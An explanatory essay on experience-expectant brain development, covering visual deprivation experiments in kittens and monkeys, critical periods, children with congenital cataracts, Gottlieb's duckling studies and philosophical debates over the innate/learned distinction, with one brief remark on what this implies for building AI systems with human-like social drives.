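# Experience-expectant development and the species-typical expectable environment

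## What it means for a developing brain to expect experience

Experience-expectant development is brain development that relies on input nearly all members of a species receive, usually at a certain age. The usual example is learning to see edges. The visual part of a child's brain needs the sight of borders between light and dark to finish wiring itself, and a child with working eyes will see such borders wherever it grows up. Experience-dependent development, by contrast, is brain change that stores information particular to one individual's life, such as the layout of a neighbourhood, and it can happen at any age.

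Greenough, Black and Wallace (1987) proposed the two terms in *Experience and Brain Development*, a review of animal research for developmental psychologists. Fandakova and Hartley (2020) still used both, with much the same meaning, in *Mechanisms of learning and plasticity in childhood and adolescence*, which introduced a collection of new studies. Greenough and colleagues used "expect" as a metaphor. They meant that certain experiences had come to every young animal in a species for so many generations that the species evolved brain tissue prepared for them at about the age they arrive.

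### Surplus connections, and connections made on demand

Neurons, or nerve cells, pass signals to one another across small junctions called synapses. A single neuron in the visual cortex may receive 10,000 to 30,000 synapses, mostly on tiny spines that stick out from its branches, the dendrites. A brain's abilities depend heavily on which neurons connect to which, and for this reason much of the research on experience and the brain is about synapses.

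Greenough and colleagues proposed that experience-expectant development works by overproducing synapses and then selecting among them. Early in life, the brain produces more synapses than it will keep, largely under internal control. Neural activity triggered by experience then determines which synapses survive, and the rest are lost in a process called pruning.

One of their two main examples lies outside the brain. In a newborn rat, each muscle fibre receives connections from several of the spinal neurons that drive movement. During the first two weeks, all but one of those connections drop out, and this loss alone turns a tangled arrangement into an orderly one. The other example is the visual cortex, where inputs from the two eyes at first overlap and later separate into alternating bands. If experimenters keep one eye closed, its inputs lose territory to those from the open eye.

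A guinea pig, which can see and walk at birth, is born with a cortex already dense with spines. A newborn mouse, blind and nearly helpless, has far fewer, and reaches a comparable density at about two weeks, when its eyes open. This is what we would expect if the surplus prepares the animal for exploring, though comparing two species cannot prove it. The timing also varies between brain regions. In humans, synapse density settles within a year or two in the visual cortex but takes ten to fourteen years in the frontal cortex.

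Extra synapses made in advance would do little to help someone learn a street, since neither when this learning will happen nor what it will involve is predictable. Greenough and colleagues therefore proposed that in experience-dependent development, new synapses form in response to the event itself, in the regions that process it, and that activity then preserves some of them. They also considered whether the brain keeps producing spare synapses everywhere throughout life and retains the few that prove useful. But in slices of hippocampus, a structure important for memory, synapses appeared within 10 to 15 minutes of electrical stimulation, much too fast for slow background turnover to explain.

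### Rats in three kinds of cage

Much of the evidence for experience-dependent change came from rats. In the 1940s the psychologist Donald Hebb raised some as pets at home and found that they learned mazes better than laboratory rats did. Later researchers compared rats in three kinds of laboratory housing. In the complex condition, about a dozen rats shared a large cage full of objects, which the experimenters typically changed every day. In the social condition, rats lived in pairs or small groups in standard cages with only food and water. In the individual condition, each rat lived alone.

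Rats that spent the weeks from weaning to late adolescence in complex cages had up to 20 per cent more dendrite per neuron in the upper visual cortex than rats that lived alone. Rats from social cages fell in between, generally closer to the solitary rats. A direct count then showed 20 to 25 per cent more synapses per neuron in the rats from complex cages than in the solitary rats, or about 2,000 more per cell. Rats that lived in small cages inside the complex environment, where they could see it but not explore it, gained little in maze performance.

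These results are awkward evidence for experience-dependent change. A rat alone in a bare cage lacks companions and anything to explore, which wild rats have always had, so part of the gap may come from missing expected input rather than ordinary learning. Greenough and colleagues saw at least the problem with the baseline. They avoided the popular label "enriched" because the big cages were rich only by comparison with a laboratory animal's dull life.

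Studies of adult animals and of training on specific tasks strengthen the case. Dendrites grew in young adult and middle-aged rats that moved into complex cages, although by 1987 nobody had reported a count of synapses per neuron in adults under these conditions. Most fibres from a rat's eye cross to the opposite half of the brain, so Chang and Greenough cut the connections between the halves, covered one eye with an opaque contact lens and trained the rats on a changing series of mazes. Neurons in the visual cortex opposite the uncovered eye grew more branches than those on the other side. Stress or hormones would have acted on both sides, so they cannot explain the difference. In another experiment, rats learned to reach into a tube for food with one forepaw, and the extra branching appeared in the forelimb area opposite that paw, while the hindlimb area showed no such asymmetry.

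More recent work complicates the view that experience adds synapses. Woods, Günar and colleagues (2026), in *Experience modifies the synaptome architecture in the developing and adult mouse brain*, mapped an average of 23.9 million excitatory synapses per mouse across 100 brain regions. Mice raised in enriched cages from birth to three months had no greater density of synapses than mice in standard cages; across subregions the median was 3 per cent lower. The mix of synapses did change, with some molecular subtypes becoming scarcer and others more common. Adult mice given one month in the enriched cages showed broadly the same pattern, which supports the claim that this kind of change remains possible at any age. The older count can still be right, because Woods and colleagues measured synapses per volume of tissue. Greenough and colleagues had also found no difference in density, because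 the rats' cortex expanded to make room for the additional branches.

### Two ends of a range

Greenough and colleagues warned that their account was simpler than the evidence. In rodents a burst of new synapses appears at about the time the eyes open, and kittens without normal vision reach a lower peak number of synapses than other kittens, so early experience may create connections as well as select among them. Later research gives experience a larger role in building connections. Gorzek and Trachtenberg (2025), in *A Critical Look at Critical Periods*, argue that vision builds detectors for combinations of features that the cortex cannot construct without it. Recordings that followed individual neurons in young mice showed cells continually joining and leaving the group that responds to both eyes. Selection from a surplus of connections therefore looks like only part of the explanation,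 even in the visual cortex, where the original case for it was strongest. Greenough and colleagues' distinction between two kinds of information has held up better than their distinction between two mechanisms.

Experience-expectant and experience-dependent information overlap, and one capacity can involve both. Nearly every child encounters a language, and the ability to acquire one seems to rely on that, but the particular language and the words the family uses vary from child to child. Vocabulary is near the experience-dependent end. The ability to tell speech sounds apart falls somewhere between, because early exposure matters a great deal but the sounds differ between communities.

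### Why leave anything to the environment

An animal that needs a particular experience at a particular age may suffer lasting impairment if the experience never comes. Greenough and colleagues thought the gain in performance outweighs that risk. If every young animal will see patterned light, genes need only outline the wiring of the visual system, and the light can supply finer detail. Gorzek and Trachtenberg add that learning early from the surroundings fits perception to the place where the animal must find food and avoid predators better than a fixed design could. The first argument relies on what is the same everywhere and the second on what differs locally, but they are compatible if the type of input is reliable and its details vary. For instance, all sighted mammals with overlapping fields of view get two slightly different images, but the exact offset depends on the individual's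 head.

The expectable environment is the set of conditions that a species' young have reliably met over its evolution and on which their development relies. Each of these conditions, such as patterned light or a responsive partner, is called an expected input. The psychoanalyst Heinz Hartmann introduced an earlier, looser version of the term, the "average expectable environment" of the child, in a 1937 lecture in Vienna that was published in German in 1939 and in English in 1958. Hartmann held that a normal newborn and this environment are "adapted to each other from the very first moment". LeVine (2012) points out in *Infant environments in psychoanalysis* that Hartmann never specified what the environment contained, or whether it was the same for all humans or differed between cultures. This omission matters more for care than for light. Caregivers are infants' main source of expected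 input. The absence of an expected input is called deprivation. *Mechanisms of neuroplasticity linking early adversity to depression*, a 2021 review, distinguishes neglect, where expected input from caregivers is missing, from abuse, where the caregiver does harm.

### Timing

A sensitive period is an age range in which a given input has unusually strong or lasting effects. A critical period is a sensitive period after which the input can no longer have its normal effect. The 2025 review *Epigenetic regulation of brain development, plasticity, and response to early-life stress* makes the same distinction, based on whether the individual can still fully recover. The same skill can show both patterns. People can learn a new language well into adulthood, but they may never reliably distinguish certain speech sounds they did not hear early in life.

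Before 1987, sensitive periods were commonly pictured as windows, a comparison that Greenough and colleagues took from the biologist Patrick Bateson. The window opens, experience can affect development for a while, and the window shuts. Greenough and colleagues accepted "sensitive period" as a useful label but complained that it explained very little. Asking what information the brain stores, and how, raises questions the window leaves out: why the arrangement evolved, what kind of experience will serve, and what the young animal does to get it. The window also suggests a fixed timetable, but experience can change the timing. Kittens that live in darkness for six months or more remain highly sensitive to the closing of one eye, long after the age when kittens reared in the light stop being affected. Gorzek and Trachtenberg now doubt that the critical period in vision has an opening. On their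 account, the period does close, but the cortex learns from the moment signals reach it.

### Infants who supply their own input

Greenough and colleagues also suspected that some kinds of expected experience "may rely largely on the infant to produce them". Their examples were smiles and noises, which might draw a more useful kind of speech from a caregiver, and the kicking by which a baby shows distress or pleasure.

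Crawling is a fuller example. Almost every infant starts to move about unaided, and the movement brings much new input. *The role of locomotion in psychological development* (Anderson, Campos and colleagues, 2013) reviews the effects. Mothers report that babies who have just begun to crawl will go straight over the edge of a bed, but start to avoid drops within two to four weeks. Infants show the same shift in laboratory tests on a glass-topped table with a visible drop beneath it. Depth perception alone cannot explain the shift, because infants see depth well two or three months before they become wary of heights. Falls are also a poor explanation, since they predict wariness weakly or not at all. Anderson and colleagues favour the explanation that moving around teaches infants to use the flow of the visual scene to keep their balance, so they feel unsteady when that flow changes at an edge.

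It is much less certain that crawling is experience-expectant in the full sense, with a surplus of synapses formed in advance. Bell and Fox recorded electrical activity from the scalps of eight-month-olds and found that activity in different brain regions varied together more closely in infants who had crawled for one to four weeks than in those who had not started or had crawled for nine weeks or more. They inferred that the brain overproduces synapses in anticipation of crawling and prunes them afterwards. Anderson and colleagues doubt this. The infants in the study crawled on hands and knees, a style babies usually reach after trying others, so the supposed beginners probably had more crawling practice than was recorded. As of 2013, nobody had attempted a replication. Scalp recordings also provide only indirect evidence about synapses.

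Innate drives are probably part of what gets an infant to smile, kick or crawl. An innate drive is a reward or aversion built in before learning, such as pain, hunger or pleasure in approval, though some developmental scientists object to the word "innate". Hunger is easier to explain than pleasure in approval. Gorzek and Trachtenberg describe behaviour as a way of correcting departures from a desired bodily state, which the hypothalamus, a small structure deep in the brain, largely sets. A drive can push an infant towards other people without specifying what the infant will learn from them.

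The question arises for AI because some researchers propose building systems with drives, rewards and aversions copied or adapted from those behind human social behaviour, hoping the systems will come to care about people. In a child, those drives operate from birth among caregivers who feed, talk and respond, but an AI would not have caregivers unless somebody arranged it. If human concern for others depends on expected input as well as on the drives, installing the drives alone might produce something quite different.

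## Deprivation experiments on vision

Vision is the best understood case of experience-expectant development, largely because experimenters can withhold visual input precisely. They can close one of a kitten's eyes at a chosen age, leave the other open for comparison, and later record from the brain cells that the closed eye would normally drive. Researchers cannot withhold a child's caregivers in this way, so the evidence that social or moral development relies on expected input is weaker and can be judged by comparison with the vision experiments.

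### Closing one eye

In the early 1960s the neurophysiologists Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel stitched shut one eye of young kittens. The lid let through dim light but not shapes. They knew that children born with a cataract, a clouded lens, often saw poorly even after surgeons removed it. Wiesel (1981), in *The Postnatal Development of the Visual Cortex and the Influence of Environment*, recalls that they left the second eye open merely as a control. This was lucky, because closing one eye had more dramatic effects than closing both.

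Kittens that had one eye closed for three months were blind in that eye when it was reopened. The main change was in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. Normally 84 per cent of cells there respond to either eye. Mitchell and Maurer (2022) report in *Critical Periods in Vision Revisited*, a review of research in animals and people, that after early closure very few responded to the deprived eye at all. Three months of closure had no effect on the one adult cat in the original study.

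Later work in monkeys showed how closing one eye changes the connections to the cortex. Alternating bands of cortex, called ocular dominance columns, serve the two eyes, and each is about half a millimetre wide. Wiesel, Hubel and their colleague Simon LeVay injected one eye with a radioactive tracer that travelled to the cortex and made that eye's bands visible. In a monkey whose right eye they had kept closed for 18 months from the age of two weeks, the open eye's bands had widened until some of them merged, leaving thin strips for the closed eye. Cells in the relay station between eye and cortex still responded briskly to the closed eye, so the fault lay in their connections to the cortex.

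Even very short closures could cause lasting damage. One monkey had an eye closed for nine days in its first month and then lived for four years with both eyes open. Sight in that eye slowly recovered to between 20/80 and 20/100 (it could see from 20 feet what a normal eye sees from 80 to 100), compared with 20/40 in the other eye. Most of the cortical cells still did not respond to the eye that had been closed. Mitchell and Maurer point out that the monkey also developed a squint, which may have limited its recovery.

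Newborn monkeys already have cortical cells that respond to lines of a particular orientation, and many that respond to both eyes, before they have seen any shapes. Depriving them of vision therefore destroys properties that were already present. Removing an input can show that the animal needs it at that age, but cannot by itself show whether the input builds an ability or maintains it. Kittens are a less clear case because they are much less mature at birth.

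### Why closing both eyes does less harm

When Wiesel and Hubel closed both of an animal's eyes, most cells still responded, though less well than usual. This suggests that when only one eye is closed, it does not lose its connections simply through lack of use. A monkey with both eyes closed for its first four weeks had a nearly normal cortex, except that few cells responded to both eyes. Many months of closure did more damage. Kittens kept in the dark for their first four months seem blind when they come out, but can eventually reach normal visual acuity.

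The usual explanation is competition. Inputs from the two eyes compete for influence over the same cells, and a weak input loses most of its influence when a strong one is present. In an invented example of how this could work, a cell has one input from each eye, and each input starts with a weight of 0.5, representing its influence on the cell. Each step multiplies each weight by (1 + 0.5 × activity), then rescales the two weights so that they sum to 1. The rescaling assumes that the cell has a fixed amount of influence to share out.

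| | Activity of the two inputs | Weights after one step | Weights after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One eye closed | 1 and 0.2 | 0.58 and 0.42 | 0.96 and 0.04 |
| Both eyes closed | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.50 |

The closed eye is equally inactive in both rows, and it loses its place only when the other eye is more active.

The rule is too simple, because any lasting difference in activity eventually gives one input nearly all the weight. With activities of 1 and 0.9, the weights reach about 0.97 and 0.03 after 100 steps. In a normal animal, most cells respond more strongly to one eye, yet the weaker input survives. Wiesel proposed that two eyes looking at the same scene send signals at the same moment, so the stronger input's activity helps to maintain the weaker one. Results from monkeys with a surgically induced squint support this. Most of the monkeys had good sight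 in each eye, but because the eyes pointed in different directions, almost no cells responded to both.

The best evidence for competition between the eyes comes from kittens with one eye closed. Cells serving that eye in the relay station between eye and cortex normally shrink. The anatomist Guillery destroyed a small patch of retina in the open eye, so that the cells serving the matching part of the closed eye had no competitor. Those cells stayed a normal size while those around them shrank. The harm done by a missing input therefore depends on what other input is arriving.

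### When the window closes

In 1970 Hubel and Wiesel reported that kittens become sensitive to eye closure in the fourth week, stay highly sensitive until the sixth to eighth week, and lose the sensitivity by about the end of the third month. Many accounts still give three or four months as the end point. Mitchell and Maurer traced that figure to a single cat examined 16 months after the closure, when it might have partly recovered. Later studies put the peak at four to five weeks, followed by a slow decline. Three months of closure still had some effect on cats aged eight or nine months but no statistically significant effect on cats aged a year, though these two results come from ten cats. The main evidence that monkeys are still sensitive at the age of one comes from a single animal deprived from that age. There is strong evidence that a critical period exists, but its exact boundaries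 are much less certain.

The period when the effects of closing an eye can be reversed can be shorter than the period when closure does damage. Wiesel and Hubel closed one eye of a kitten for three months, then opened it and closed the other for three more. Of 54 cells, 45 still responded only to the eye that had been open first. In other kittens, switching which eye was closed reversed the effect completely at five weeks but did nothing at 14 weeks. In monkeys, switching no longer helped after nine and a half months, although closing an eye could still do harm at a year.

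Different abilities also have different sensitive periods. Nigel Daw and colleagues let kittens see movement in only one direction through one eye, then switched both the eye and the direction. Most cells ended up responding to the eye that had been open last, but to the direction the kittens had seen first. The period for direction had ended while the period for eye preference was still open. Wiesel thought that language, memory and personality might each have their own programme of development too. If so, we can infer little about the timing of a sensitive period for one social ability from evidence about another.

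Kittens reared in the dark stay sensitive to eye closure for longer because darkness slows both the rise and the decline of sensitivity. Stitching both eyelids shut does not have this effect. Evidently the dim, unpatterned light that passes through the lids is enough for sensitivity to rise and decline on schedule, although it cannot replace patterned vision. The expected input thus helps to end the sensitive period as well as to shape what develops during it, and a poor version of the input may bring the period to an end without supporting normal development.

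Dark rearing has less specific effects than closing one eye. Greenough and colleagues noted that it can disturb an animal's hormones, its feeding and its mother's behaviour, and in some species it damages the retina. When only one eye is closed, the open eye controls for most of these general effects, although the closed eye becomes very short-sighted.

### What opens and closes the period

The critical period begins when certain inhibitory neurons mature. These neurons contain a protein called parvalbumin and release GABA, a chemical that makes other neurons less active. *Glial regulation of critical period plasticity* reviews experiments in which researchers changed when the period starts. Drugs that strengthen the effect of GABA made it start early, and deleting a gene that mice need to make enough GABA could delay it permanently. The role of inhibition also helps to explain the effect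 of darkness. Inhibition in the visual cortex triples in strength before and during the critical period, and *GABA through the Ages* reports that dark rearing prevents this increase. Light also prompts the transfer of a protein, Otx2, from the retina to the parvalbumin neurons, which helps them mature.

Several molecular "brakes" then reduce the cortex's capacity to change. The best known are perineuronal nets, a mesh of proteins and sugars that forms around the parvalbumin neurons and stabilises their synapses. When researchers used an enzyme to dissolve the nets in the visual cortex of adult rats, closing one eye could again shift the balance between the eyes, as *From Resilience to Vulnerability* describes. *Chondroitin Sulfate Is Required for Onset and Offset of Critical Period Plasticity* reports that, in mice, one of the nets' main ingredients is also necessary for the critical period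 to begin.

A period of darkness can sometimes help animals recover from early visual deprivation. Mitchell and Maurer describe kittens that had one eye closed for a week at a month old, which left it with poor sight. Eight weeks later the kittens spent ten days in total darkness, and within about a week of coming out, the weak eye had normal acuity. The treatment abruptly stopped working at about six months of age and failed in adult cats, although ten days of darkness did help adult rats. In young mice, Erchova, Vasalauskaite and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancement of visual cortex plasticity by dark exposure*, found that a week of darkness made recovery slightly faster but no more complete after three weeks.

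Nobody has yet turned this biology into a treatment for people. Existing drugs that act on the relevant molecules in mice have so far failed to help adults with amblyopia, or "lazy eye", the poor sight that results from abnormal early vision. One reason for caution about rodent results is that closing one eye for a long time cuts a mouse's acuity in that eye by roughly a third, whereas in monkeys it can leave that eye about a hundred times worse than the other.

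### Children born with cataracts

A dense cataract blocks patterned vision much as a stitched eyelid does, and surgery ends the deprivation. The comparison is imperfect because surgeons remove the eye's lens, and the child then needs a contact lens, glasses or an implant. Doctors also usually ask parents to patch the better eye for part of the day.

Children with a cataract in one eye end up with worse vision in that eye than children with cataracts in both, as the competition account predicts. Glänzer, Dalbah and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Term Visual Acuity in Young Children After Lensectomy for Congenital Cataract*, followed 116 patients at a German hospital. Six years after surgery, acuity in the treated eye averaged 20/200 in children with one affected eye. In children with two, even the worse eye averaged 20/63. Part of the gap may have other causes, since the children with one affected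 eye had surgery later on average and more often had other eye malformations.

The evidence on early surgery is less clear. Several earlier studies found better acuity when surgery came before about six to eight weeks of age. Glänzer and colleagues found no significant link, and among children with one cataract, those treated in the first four months had the worst average result. Timing may still matter, because surgeons may operate first on the densest cataracts, which would make early surgery a sign of worse deprivation. Very early surgery also carries risks. Of the 26 eyes treated before six weeks, 10 developed glaucoma, which can itself damage sight.

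Comparing cataracts present from birth with cataracts that develop later avoids some of this difficulty. *Postural control depends on early visual experience* included 11 people with each kind, who had surgery at similar ages, about seven and nine years on average. Those born with cataracts had an average acuity of about 20/155, and the others about 20/27. Early vision seems to give lasting protection, although the groups are small and the later cataracts may have blocked less light.

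Some harm from early visual deprivation appears only years later. Infants treated early for a cataract in one eye, with extensive patching of the other, can reach normal acuity by their first birthday. From about the age of two, they fall behind because the treated eye does not improve as fast as a normal one. Researchers call this a sleeper effect. A study that ended at 12 months would have missed the deficit, and studies of early social deprivation could miss delayed harm in the same way.

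The ages at which deprivation can harm a visual ability cannot be inferred from the ages at which that ability normally develops. Acuity reaches adult levels at six or seven, but deprivation can damage it until about ten. The ability to judge which way a field of dots is drifting improves until about twelve, yet only deprivation that begins in roughly the first year harms it.

Children treated for cataracts in both eyes usually do better than children treated for one, but on this motion task they did worse. They needed a signal 4.9 times as strong as normal to judge the direction, compared with 1.5 times for children treated for one. Mitchell and Maurer suggest that a single good eye keeps supplying input to the higher visual areas, whereas without input from either eye, those areas may begin to process sound. Brain scans show that sounds activate the visual cortex of people who had cataracts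 in both eyes. Losing part of an expected input can thus be better or worse than losing all of it, depending on the ability.

Late treatment still brings considerable recovery. A Tibetan girl who had apparently been blind from infancy had surgery at 44 months. She looked at objects within minutes of having her bandages removed, avoided obstacles by the end of the day, and learned the names of colours on the fourth day. Other abilities, including fine acuity and some aspects of perceiving faces, remain impaired for life. In *Altered visual cortex excitatory/inhibitory ratio following transient congenital visual deprivation in humans*, Pant, Pitchaimuthu and colleagues (2025) scanned ten people who had been blind for an average of 12 years. Years after surgery, their visual cortex had a lower ratio of excitatory to inhibitory chemicals than that of sighted people. Pant and colleagues speculate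 that the extra inhibition compensates for a cortex that became too excitable during blindness. Consistent with this, the patients with the lowest ratios saw best.

Vision can improve even in adulthood. Seven adults born with cataracts in both eyes played a first-person shooter for 40 hours over four weeks. Most improved in acuity, contrast sensitivity and motion perception, and the gains were still there nine months later. None of these abilities reached normal levels, and the players' ability to see depth by combining the two eyes' images did not improve.

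## Objections to dividing traits into innate and learned

A kitten that grows up with one eye closed sees badly through it, so normal sight must need patterned light. The opposite result, in which an animal develops a trait normally without some input, is harder to interpret. Critics have long argued that it is a mistake to call the trait innate on that basis. Their arguments also bear on experience-expectant development, because the term looks like a halfway category between innate and learned. If those two concepts are confused, a category between them may be too.

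### What rearing an animal alone can prove

Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen founded ethology, the biological study of animal behaviour, in Europe around the time of the Second World War. *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2009, revised 2022) sets out their early criteria for calling a behaviour innate. The behaviour had to take a constant form, occur throughout the species, and appear fully formed in animals that had grown up alone and never practised it. A standard example is a newly hatched chick pecking at grain. The main test was the deprivation experiment, in which an experimenter might raise a songbird from the egg without letting it hear its own species. If the bird sang the usual song the following spring, the song counted as innate.

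The American psychologist Daniel Lehrman attacked this reasoning in 1953, citing cases in which supposedly fixed behaviour depended on feedback from the surroundings, even in animals reared alone. The more damaging objection was logical. A songbird in a soundproof box still has food, warmth, light and its own body. If it still develops its usual song, the experiment shows only that it does not need to hear other birds sing.

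Leading researchers met in Paris in 1954 to argue about instinct (Kohn 2024, *A Discussion on Instinct, Paris, 1954*). Tinbergen largely came to accept the objections to dividing behaviour into innate and learned. By 1963 he thought it "heuristically harmful" to call behaviour innate, and agreed that a deprivation experiment can show only which factor made no difference.

Lorenz kept the dichotomy, as *The instinct concept of the early Konrad Lorenz* points out, but in 1965 he applied it to the information behind traits instead of the traits themselves. An adaptive trait fits its environment, and something must explain that fit. People get calluses where their hands rub against things, so the pattern reflects each person's experience. Ostriches hatch with calluses where their legs will later press on the ground. The ostrich's own experience cannot explain this, so Lorenz concluded that the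 information must be in its genes, which natural selection had shaped by a kind of trial and error. On this view, if experimenters raise an animal without any experience that could inform it about some feature of the world, and its behaviour still fits that feature, they have shown that the information was inherited.

### The duckling's own voice

*Experiential Canalization of Behavioral Development* (Gottlieb, 1991) summarises about two decades of experiments on ducklings, the best known on this question. A mallard hen uses an assembly call to lead her young out of the nest. Gottlieb hatched mallard ducklings in incubators, where they never heard a hen, then played them the calls of a mallard and a wood duck at the same time. They approached the mallard call. By the early criteria of Lorenz and Tinbergen, this preference was innate.

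Mallard embryos start to vocalise before they hatch, so each hears itself and usually its siblings. Gottlieb prevented some embryos from hearing themselves or their siblings. After hatching, these ducklings responded as readily to the assembly calls of other species as to the mallard's.

To a human ear, the embryo's sounds are nothing like the hen's call, but the two share more abstract features. Mallard ducklings are drawn to a call that repeats at about four notes per second, and their own calls before hatching contain that feature. Wood ducklings respond to a fall in pitch at around 1,200 hertz, which their own calls also contain. Hearing the embryonic call after hatching does not help, and the duckling's later calls cannot replace it because they no longer have these features.

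Gottlieb next asked whether the early sound also protects ducklings from becoming attached to the wrong species. Earlier work had shown that muted ducklings could learn to prefer a chicken's call to a wood duck's, or the reverse. Gottlieb admits doubting that such training could outweigh the call of the duckling's own species. But muted ducklings became attached to another species' call even when the mallard call was available in the same test, while ducklings that had heard the embryonic call resisted. The sound before hatching therefore does more than trigger a preference that is already formed.

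The mallard embryo's own call fully meets the definition of an expected input. Practically every mallard hears it at a particular age, and the normal preference for the mother's call depends on it. Yet a researcher listing what a duckling needs to recognise its mother would be unlikely to include the duckling's own voice, and an embryo incubated alone still hears itself.

Other expected inputs are just as hard to guess. Chicks that could not see their own toes for the first two days after hatching stared at mealworms instead of eating them. Lickliter and Gottlieb (1988), in *Social specificity*, studied ducklings that had seen a stuffed mallard hen. Those that then spent time with broodmates later preferred her to an unfamiliar hen of another species, the redhead. Those that stayed alone could not tell the two apart. According to *Exposure to calls before hatching affects the post-hatching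 behaviour of domestic chickens*, some sounds that reach the egg change how the bird later responds to entirely different calls.

Celia Moore found that testosterone affects a male rat's sexual behaviour partly through its mother. Testosterone in a male pup's urine makes the mother lick it more, and the licking contributes to its adult behaviour. Biologists used to attribute this behaviour to testosterone acting early on the rat's brain. Grossi, Duchesne and Maney (2026), in *Developmental and dynamic systems*, cite the ducklings and the rats as evidence that an animal helps to produce the conditions for its own development.

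The animal's starting material still matters. *When sounds come alive* reports that researchers transplanted developing nervous tissue from quail embryos into chicken embryos, and the chicks that hatched began to prefer quail calls. This result is compatible with Gottlieb's, because nervous tissue that differs between species may still need a particular sound at a particular time.

Gottlieb's duckling experiments are also consistent with Lorenz's 1965 argument. A duckling hatched in an incubator has never heard a hen, but its own calls have the same rhythm as hers, and past selection is the obvious candidate to explain the match. Gottlieb did refute the inference that an animal reared without a mother has developed without relevant experience.

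### Equal treatment for genes and surroundings

One strain of laboratory rat reliably develops high blood pressure, but not when ordinary mothers nurse the pups. Ordinary pups nursed by mothers of the susceptible strain do not develop it either. Gottlieb concludes that the cause lies in the relationship between pup and mother rather than in either one.

Developmental systems theory generalises this conclusion. It treats a trait as the joint product of genes, cells, the organism's own activity and surroundings that reliably recur in each generation. The psychologist and philosopher Susan Oyama provided much of its argument in the 1980s. What a gene does depends on the state of its cell, which depends in turn on neighbouring cells, the rest of the body and the world outside. The effect of an environmental factor likewise depends on the organism it reaches. Neither genes nor environment can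 therefore contain a description of the finished trait that the other carries out. The information that shapes the trait arises during development, and responsibility for the result, in Oyama's words, "cannot be partitioned among the parts of the system".

For example, if an experimenter moves tissue from the head region of a young embryo to its back, it develops into back tissue. If the move comes later, the tissue can grow into an eye on the back, even though its genes are the same in both cases.

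Geneticists can sensibly divide up the differences within a stated group in stated conditions, but they cannot say how much of one plant's height its genes produced. The philosopher Elliott Sober made this point with corn plants. In a simplified version, variety A grows to 10 units and variety B to 15 in each of two fertilisers, so all the variation in height comes from the variety. In a second comparison, varieties B and C both grow to 15 in the second fertiliser and 25 in a third, so all the variation comes from the fertiliser. A plant of variety B in the second fertiliser belongs to both comparisons, yet its height is "genetic" in one and "environmental" in the other.

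Oyama's argument goes further than the undisputed point that genes and environment both matter. In the 1990s, the philosopher Paul Griffiths and the evolutionary biologist Russell Gray drew from it the parity thesis, which holds that genetic and non-genetic factors are on a par in development and deserve the same explanatory treatment. For example, the Y chromosome lets us predict the sex of a human embryo, and the temperature of the egg lets us predict sex equally well in many reptiles. Genes are not special merely because natural selection shaped them to do their job, since selection also shaped the parents' habit of building nests of rotting vegetation that keep the eggs at a suitable temperature.

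In *Varieties of Parity*, Stegmann (2012) separates several claims that the parity thesis covers. The claim that other factors are as necessary as genes is uncontroversial, but the claim that every necessary factor plays the same role is much less obvious. A developing duck needs oxygen as much as it needs its genes, but oxygen doesn't explain why it grows into a duck instead of a chicken.

### Eight meanings of one word

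In 2006, the philosopher Matteo Mameli and the biologist Patrick Bateson collected 26 definitions of "innate" from science and philosophy. Some depended on ideas as unclear as innateness itself, some applied to no trait, and some applied to every trait. Mameli and Bateson found no obvious fault in eight. Gottlieb's ducklings are a useful test of the remaining definitions.

| A trait is innate if... | Does the mallard's preference qualify? |
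|---|---|
| it appears reliably at a particular stage of life | Yes, at hatching |
| it develops abnormally under conditions the species never met in its past | Yes, when an experimenter silences the embryo |
| it does not come from a mechanism that evolved to give different results in different conditions, or from abnormal conditions | Probably |
| changing it would harm the development of other traits | Plausible |
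| it develops despite certain changes in the surroundings | Yes if the hen is missing, no if the embryonic call is missing |
| it withstands certain changes in the surroundings once it has developed | Yes, it resists the calls of other species |
| the whole species shows it | Yes |
| it is a Darwinian adaptation | Probably |

The preference passes almost every test and still depends on experience. It illustrates the practical danger that Mameli and Bateson had in mind, in which a researcher shows that a trait has one of these properties, calls it innate, and then assumes it has another, usually that the surroundings do not matter. Whether the eight properties tend to occur together is an empirical question. The philosopher Muhammad Ali Khalidi thinks they do within psychology, while the philosopher Nicholas Shea thinks recent biology suggests they do not.

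Surveys suggest that people slide easily from one meaning of "innate" to another. Griffiths and colleagues described birdsong to people without scientific training and varied whether the song was fixed, typical of the species, or useful to the bird. Each of these features made people more willing to call the song innate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that scientists gave similar answers, although few took part. Griffiths, among others, would drop the word from science. The philosopher Fiona Cowie disagrees, arguing that a vague concept can be fruitful and that research on language acquisition has benefited a lot from this one. The history of research on instinct is less encouraging. Between 1900 and 1920, authors in Britain and the United States published more than 600 books and articles on the subject, and hardly anyone cites them now.

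### Defences of the distinction

A theory of development should explain why some traits turn out much the same in very different circumstances. In the 1940s the biologist C. H. Waddington pictured development as a ball rolling down a landscape of valleys. The deeper the valley, the harder it is to knock the ball out of it. Waddington called this resistance to disturbance canalisation. André Ariew proposes that a trait is innate to the degree that its development is canalised against changes in the environment. His account can explain why a universal trait need not be innate. All humans acquire similar gut bacteria, for example, but only because they all pick them up from their surroundings, so on this account the bacteria are not innate.

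Gottlieb objected that Waddington's landscape is a metaphor with no mechanism, and that experience can canalise development as well as genes can, as hearing the embryonic call helps to do in mallards. Griffiths and Edouard Machery add that a trait has no single degree of canalisation. A male cowbird's song depends less on hearing other males than a song sparrow's does, but more on how females respond during courtship. Which song is more innate therefore depends on which factor is meant. Canalisation can still describe how strongly one trait resists one kind of change.

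Shea's reply is the most useful one for thinking about expected input. Shea accepts a limited version of the parity thesis, on which only some non-genetic factors are on a par with genes. A factor does not qualify just because development requires it. Genes are special because they carry inherited representations, which are information that selection has shaped to pass between generations and that guides development to fit the environment. Some non-genetic factors may do this too. A reptile's nest temperature looks like a candidate, but gravity does not, because no parent's ancestors were selected for supplying it. This view keeps Lorenz's correct point that adaptive fit needs a source, without assuming that the source is always DNA. It also lets biologists investigate case by case which factors are on a par with genes.

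In *Conceived This Way*, Robert Northcott and Gualtiero Piccinini defend a definition closer to the everyday one. They hold that a trait is innate to the degree that factors inside the organism at its origin cause it, and acquired to the degree that outside factors do. They use recent work on causation to measure each contribution. The ducklings are a difficult case for this account. The same sound tunes an embryo's hearing and produces the same preference whether it comes from the embryo or a sibling, but the process would seem to count as largely innate in the first case and partly acquired in the second.

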